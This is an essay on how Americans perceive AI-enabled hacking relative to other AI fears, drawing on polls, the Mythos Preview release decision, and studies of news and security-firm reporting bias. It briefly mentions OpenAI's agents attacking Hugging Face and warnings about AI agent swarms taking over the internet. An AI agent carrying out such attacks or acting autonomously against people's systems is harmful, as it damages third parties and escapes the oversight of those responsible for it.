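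Respondents in this survey chose their top three hopes for AI but did not rank their fears. The 64% is the share who were worried about job loss, and some of them may have been more worried about crime. The fieldwork also ended four months before the Mythos announcement.

A different survey reverses the order. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), cyber-terrorism ranked fourth, with 55.9% of people afraid or very afraid of it, while AI replacing people at work frightened 49.2%. The survey asked 1,015 adults about more than 60 fears, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025). A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so cyber-terrorism could easily have ranked a few places higher or lower in another sample, but its lead over job loss is probably real.

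The two surveys are compatible because the item about cyber-terrorism didn't mention AI. Americans can fear cyber attacks more than AI taking jobs, yet think of jobs first when asked about AI. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample about "cyber attacks" and the other half about "cyber attacks that use AI". If the answers were about the same, mentioning AI would add little to an existing fear.

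### Hacking, fraud, privacy and foreign attack

The strongest support for the idea that security is a leading worry comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in June and July 2026. Of the six areas of life it covered, people were most pessimistic about privacy and data security.

| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
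| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% |

Privacy leads by eight points, more than the gap of about five points that sampling error could explain between two of these areas. General dislike of AI does not explain the lead either. Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who did not use it, but the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about privacy (69% and 68%).

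However, the 69% figure doesn't measure how many people fear hackers, because the question combined several concerns. Some respondents may have expected thieves to steal medical records, while others may have objected to an AI company keeping private conversations or a government using AI to watch people, neither of which requires hacking. In the Chapman survey, 52.7% of people were afraid of the government tracking their personal data and 50.7% were afraid of companies doing so, not far below the share who feared cyber-terrorism.

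Pew Research Center's question about whether AI would make people's information "less secure" is more closely related to hacking, though it also covers careless storage. Only 3% expected AI to make their information more secure, so few people seem to have thought of AI as a way to repair software. That is understandable, since the poll took place two months before Project Glasswing.

Most fraud requires a convincing message but no software flaw. Of the people Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 68% expected AI to make scams and attacks more common and 4% expected it to make them less common. Some of those who expected an increase may not have felt in much danger, though, since 71% of respondents thought they knew at least a fair amount about how to avoid scams.

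The Gallup figure is even weaker evidence of public concern about hacking. It covers a period as long as 20 years, and a foreign government could use AI to attack the United States with drones or propaganda instead. People can also think an attack is likely without worrying much about it.

Businesses give a clearer answer. *Businesses fear cyberattacks more than anything else* (Geller, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer Travelers, in which companies feared cyber attacks most, partly because of AI and suppliers. Travelers also said that many companies still weren't preparing thoroughly enough. Insurers benefit from fear of cyber attacks, but the ranking is plausible because companies and households have different worries. Ransomware can stop a factory, while its owner may see AI that replaces workers as a saving. It is therefore more accurate to call cyber attacks a leading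 worry for businesses than for the general public.

### People or autonomous agents

Quinnipiac published its poll about two weeks after Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet. Even then, more Americans were worried about people who use AI than about agents acting alone. Of those polled, 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. The question covered every kind of harm, so it doesn't show what people think of hacking in particular.

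In a late 2025 survey by Anthropic, people similarly mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The surveys used different questions, so comparing them doesn't establish whether fear of agents grew during 2026.

People who chose human misuse may also worry about agents. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so the 52% is not evidence that the public dismisses that danger. But the result suggests that an account of criminals using AI fits most people's existing worries better than an account of agents that attack on their own.

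### Did the alarm over Mythos reach the public?

Companies' decisions about their models may be one reason cyber attacks became so prominent. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, journalists had something more definite to report than a general warning. The Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to survey people shortly before and after the announcement, and 1,241 people took part both times.

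| | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 16 June–19 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expected AI to have a negative impact on the US | 42% | 39% |
| Thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the last of these changes is clearly larger than chance would explain. In those four months, Anthropic announced Mythos, bank supervisors met lenders about it, and the US government ordered two related models offline. People changed their minds about data centres, but the public as a whole did not report hearing more about AI or become more pessimistic about it.

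This is evidence that the spring's news about hacking did not transform public opinion, but it doesn't prove that the news had no effect. People may have heard about as much news as before, but with more of it about hacking, and the pollsters asked about privacy only in the summer. Both surveys also came before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Company decisions had a much clearer effect on officials and specialists, who held meetings, wrote open letters and argued about the model for months. Cyber attacks could therefore become a central example in arguments about AI risk without being most people's main fear.

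### A fear older than AI

Americans worried about catastrophic cyber attacks long before chatbots could write code. The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" dates from 1991, and Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. In 2015 cyber-terrorism ranked second, after government corruption, in the Chapman survey of Americans' fears. That year James Clapper, the director of US national intelligence, told Congress that "Cyber Armageddon" did not reflect the threats the country faced.

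Reid writes in a dissertation on cyber conflict that polls show the public fears cyber attacks more than any other kind of conflict or crime. The 2025 Chapman results mostly fit this if corruption doesn't count as a crime, but the margins were small: 55.9% feared cyber-terrorism, 55.3% another world war and 53.7% Russian nuclear weapons.

The supposed attacker has changed over time. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes how attention turned to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then to hostile states, including Saddam Hussein's Iraq, before the 2003 war. Later US policy documents put more emphasis on states and their proxies stealing secrets. Throughout, advocates of cyber security used similar disaster scenarios. AI agents could replace the attacker in these scenarios with few other changes.

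In 2009 Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued that people turn cyber security into a matter of national survival in three connected ways: they describe a chain of failures that spreads from computers to the whole of society, they link that disaster to ordinary experiences such as a virus on a home computer, and they rely on technical experts whose judgement most of the audience can't check. The Mythos debate had all three elements: warnings about banks and power supplies, advice to update personal devices, and specialists reasoning from unpublished exploits. The theory helps describe the debate, but it doesn't show how much each element affected what people believed. It also doesn't show whether the danger is real, because experts can use the same language about a real threat.

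Direct evidence shows that the fear of cyber attacks came before AI, but it is only plausible that this fear then carried over to AI. The 2026 Chapman results suggest that other worries about AI grew faster. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt officials and a world war took the first two places, so cyber-terrorism was not among the top three.

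The article's full headline said Americans were more scared of AI than of "a loved one getting cancer", but the survey asked about loved ones becoming seriously ill. It also ranked fears by how many people have them, not by how strong they are. A parent may be slightly afraid of AI's effect on elections and terrified of a child's illness.

### Fraud close to home

People may also readily connect AI with online crime because such crime is familiar to them, whereas very few have met anyone who built a weapon with an AI system's help. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of American adults have had fraudulent charges on a bank card, and that 32% had experienced at least one of six kinds of scam or attack in the previous year. In an AP-NORC (2026) survey of 1,133 adults in February 2026, 51% said that someone they knew, such as a friend or relative, had lost money to a scam.

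In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, the age groups that had suffered more were less worried, which suggests that personal experience is not the main cause of worry.

| | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have experienced an online scam or attack | 73% | 66% |
| Have lost money to one | 26% | 15% |
| Know at least a fair amount about avoiding them | 78% | 64% |
| Call them a major problem for the country | 65% | Nearly 90% |

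Older people had lost money less often but were much more likely to see a major problem. They may feel less able to protect themselves, or know more victims of their own age. The question about a major problem also measures people's view of the country, which can differ from fear for themselves. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that people worry because they have been victims.

Familiarity also doesn't explain why cyber attacks would stand out from other harms. Anthropic points out that all five of the most common fears in its survey had a precedent in older technology, including job losses from automation and misinformation on social media. Common experience of fraud probably makes warnings about AI scams easy to believe. But none of these polls compares victims' worry about AI with other people's, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

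### Which attacks become news

News coverage can make some attacks familiar to people who have never experienced them. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets describe a study they did with Christos Makridis. They took cyber operations from security firms' reports, measured how much news coverage each received, and used regression to estimate how each feature of an operation affected its coverage, controlling for the others.

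| Feature | What they expected to attract coverage | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Disruption or destruction | More stories than for spying, but the difference could be chance |
| Target | Important or symbolic targets | Less coverage when the target was military or financial |
| Sophistication | Use of a zero-day | Significantly more coverage |
| Origin | Russia, China, Iran or North Korea | No significant link |

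The Mask, an advanced spying campaign that had been running since at least 2007, made few headlines when Kaspersky Lab revealed it in 2014. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics, produced more than 2,000 news stories. These two cases, which open the study, suggest that disruption attracts journalists, but the full data didn't clearly confirm this. The features in the study also explained only a limited part of the differences in coverage.

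Mythos Preview became famous because Anthropic said it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. If journalists treat zero-days in AI announcements as the study found they treated them in earlier attacks, such claims should receive more attention than AI-written scam emails, which affect many more households. This is an inference, because the study covers real operations, not companies' tests.

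European news has a different bias. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023) compares coverage with a database of cyber incidents and finds that EU media give too much attention to attacks that deface websites or flood them with traffic, and too little to data theft and hijacked systems, which often do more damage. On average, news of an incident appeared six months after it began. People who learn about attacks from this coverage will have a poor idea of which are common and which are serious.

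Coverage is not uniformly alarmist, though. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* examined 535 news items from 31 outlets between 2008 and 2013, and found that journalists' descriptions of cyber-terrorists, their targets and the size of the threat varied more than critics of the coverage tend to suggest.

### What security firms leave out

Journalists rely heavily on security firms for information, and the firms choose which attacks to describe. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They expected firms to write about wealthy or famous victims, who resemble potential customers, and to neglect activists, journalists and charities that can't afford their services.

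The results fit that expectation. Cybers Guards' *Cyber security industry focus on high end economic espionage* cites the paper's finding that 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society and that only 22 made it their main subject. Most of the independent centres' reports concentrated on such threats.

One case in the paper is that of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who made satirical videos. In October 2018, Citizen Lab, a university group that studies digital threats to activists, revealed that someone had infected his phone with commercial spyware, and it linked the operator to the Saudi government. Abdulaziz had been working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after Citizen Lab revealed its findings. A threat report that dealt only with banks, factories and government networks would leave out attacks like this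 one.

The comparison doesn't show how common such attacks are. Many independent centres exist to study threats to activists, so their reports, like the commercial ones, are not a random sample. Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the paper, founded Citizen Lab. But the study is good evidence that someone who read only commercial reports would learn little about these victims.

Security firms had a reason to publish dramatic cases. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay quote a 2015 paper by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then at Kaspersky, who called the intended result of public reporting "a PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns respect. In 2026 he complained that people were using cyber security as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. A researcher at another firm told Maschmeyer and his colleagues that an attack needed something unique, such as a zero-day, to be included in a public report.

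A zero-day can therefore make an attack more likely to be selected twice, first by security firms for their reports and then by newspapers for coverage. As an invented example, suppose attackers carry out 1,000 operations and use a zero-day in 100 of them. Security firms publish reports on 30 of those 100 and on 45 of the other 900. Newspapers then cover 15 of the 30 and five of the 45. Newspaper readers hear about 20 attacks, and 75% of them used a zero-day, compared with only 10% of all operations. Maschmeyer and Smeets describe this "double bias" in similar terms.

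A more sophisticated attack does not necessarily do more harm, and assuming that it does is the main danger for readers. According to the paper, as quoted by SecureWorld, the usual picture implies a link between "technical sophistication and threat level" that doesn't hold in practice. For example, a stolen password can ruin a company, while a sophisticated exploit may never be used outside a laboratory.

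All these reports came out before AI companies became major publishers of threat reports. The same incentives probably apply to AI companies, although Anthropic did describe the activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks. Nobody has yet repeated the count for AI companies' reports, so the extent of their bias is unknown.

### Do frightening warnings work?

People who warn about AI attacks usually want someone to act, but researchers disagree about whether fear helps. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing something bad that will happen if they don't follow its advice.

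In October 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyber attack that cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. Communication researchers at the University of Utah collected 16,501 tweets about it and analysed a random tenth of them, looking for signs that viewers thought the threat was serious, knew what to do about it or had given up. They concluded that extreme scenarios without useful advice can make people fatalistic and less willing to act.

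That evidence is fairly weak. About 70% of the tweets in the sample repeated or slightly changed someone else's, so the sample contained far fewer separate reactions than tweets. People who tweet during a television programme may not resemble other viewers, and a tweet saying that everyone is doomed doesn't show how its writer behaved afterwards. The study also had no comparable group that watched a calmer programme, so it was not an experiment.

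Research on fear appeals in general is more favourable to them. Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study had a comparison group and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) reports a small but significant effect and no sign of backfiring. Fear appeals worked better when the message explained how to avoid the danger and when people had to act only once.

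This is much stronger evidence than the tweets, but a message that recommends a vaccine differs from a film in which society collapses and viewers can do little about it. The two findings are compatible if fear helps people who have something useful to do and discourages those who don't. The Five Eyes warning in June, which included five practical steps, is closer to the messages that work. Amodei's botnet warning gave ordinary readers nothing to do, but he was asking governments and AI companies to act, and studies of the general public provide little evidence about how they would respond.

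News reports often omit advice on how people can protect themselves. Meißner analysed 574 items from German online media and 30 television broadcasts and found that they highlighted threats more often than protective measures. They also rarely described citizens as having any responsibility for security. A reader of such coverage could easily learn that AI makes hacking easier without learning that installing updates quickly would help.

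Whether a cyber attack is lethal can also affect what people want from government. According to a student's summary of an experiment by Snider and colleagues (Lamell, 2024, *Article #1 Review*), people shown news of lethal cyber attacks were more in favour of policies to alert the public, while those shown news of non-lethal attacks were more in favour of government oversight of cyber security. The experiment was not about AI, but it is a reason to be careful with imagined death tolls in AI warnings.

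Exaggeration has drawbacks even when it gets attention. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that rhetoric such as the British minister Pat McFadden's remarks about Russian cyber attacks helps Russia by making Western countries look vulnerable. It argues that officials should be precise about what they mean by a threat. Precision would also make warnings easier to check. The paper's argument is about strategy, and it does not measure how such rhetoric affects the public.

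### Why companies and officials keep using the example

Companies had their own reasons, apart from public opinion, to choose hacking as an example. They sell models to programmers, and a model that is good at programming is often good at finding software flaws too, as Mythos Preview was. A company deciding whether to release a coding model therefore has to consider hacking, and its decision becomes public evidence that the company takes the risk seriously.

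There is direct evidence that companies make decisions this way. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI classified its GPT-6.2 models as Critical under its cyber security criteria. These release decisions may also be partly a result of hacking's prominence, if companies paid special attention to hacking because governments and customers already worried about it.

Governments and businesses were also unusually well prepared to respond. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos, countries had cyber security agencies, software makers had procedures for receiving private reports of flaws, and insurers had staff to handle claims after break-ins. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve could call in bank executives within hours because banks already had security teams and supervisors who knew what to ask. By contrast, no office is obviously responsible for handling a warning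 that AI will make people unable to think for themselves, although more than half of Americans in the Anthropic survey were worried about it.

The quick response is well documented, but it is harder to establish whether it explains why hacking attracted more attention than other AI risks. A fair test would compare it with the response to equally strong evidence about another harm, such as job losses, and no such comparison exists. The existence of an agency can't be the whole explanation, because labour ministries and statistical offices are also long established. It may matter more that cyber security agencies can issue specific instructions the same day.

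Hacking is also easy to demonstrate, because running a model on a simulated network like AISI's gives a clear result within days. Measuring AI's effect on employment requires months of data and a good estimate of what would have happened without AI. A simulated network is also a safe substitute for a real target, whereas nobody can safely build a biological weapon to test a model's instructions.

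Reid contrasts cyber weapons with nuclear ones, whose power became obvious to everyone in the Second World War. Cyber attacks have had no comparable demonstration. Laboratory tests may partly provide one for officials, who can watch a model do something that earlier models could not. This plausibly helped make hacking the standard example, but no study has tested whether demonstrations persuade officials or the public more than statistics do.

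A convincing demonstration can also lead people to give too much weight to capability, which is only the first step towards harm. Job losses are harder to demonstrate quickly but could affect more people.
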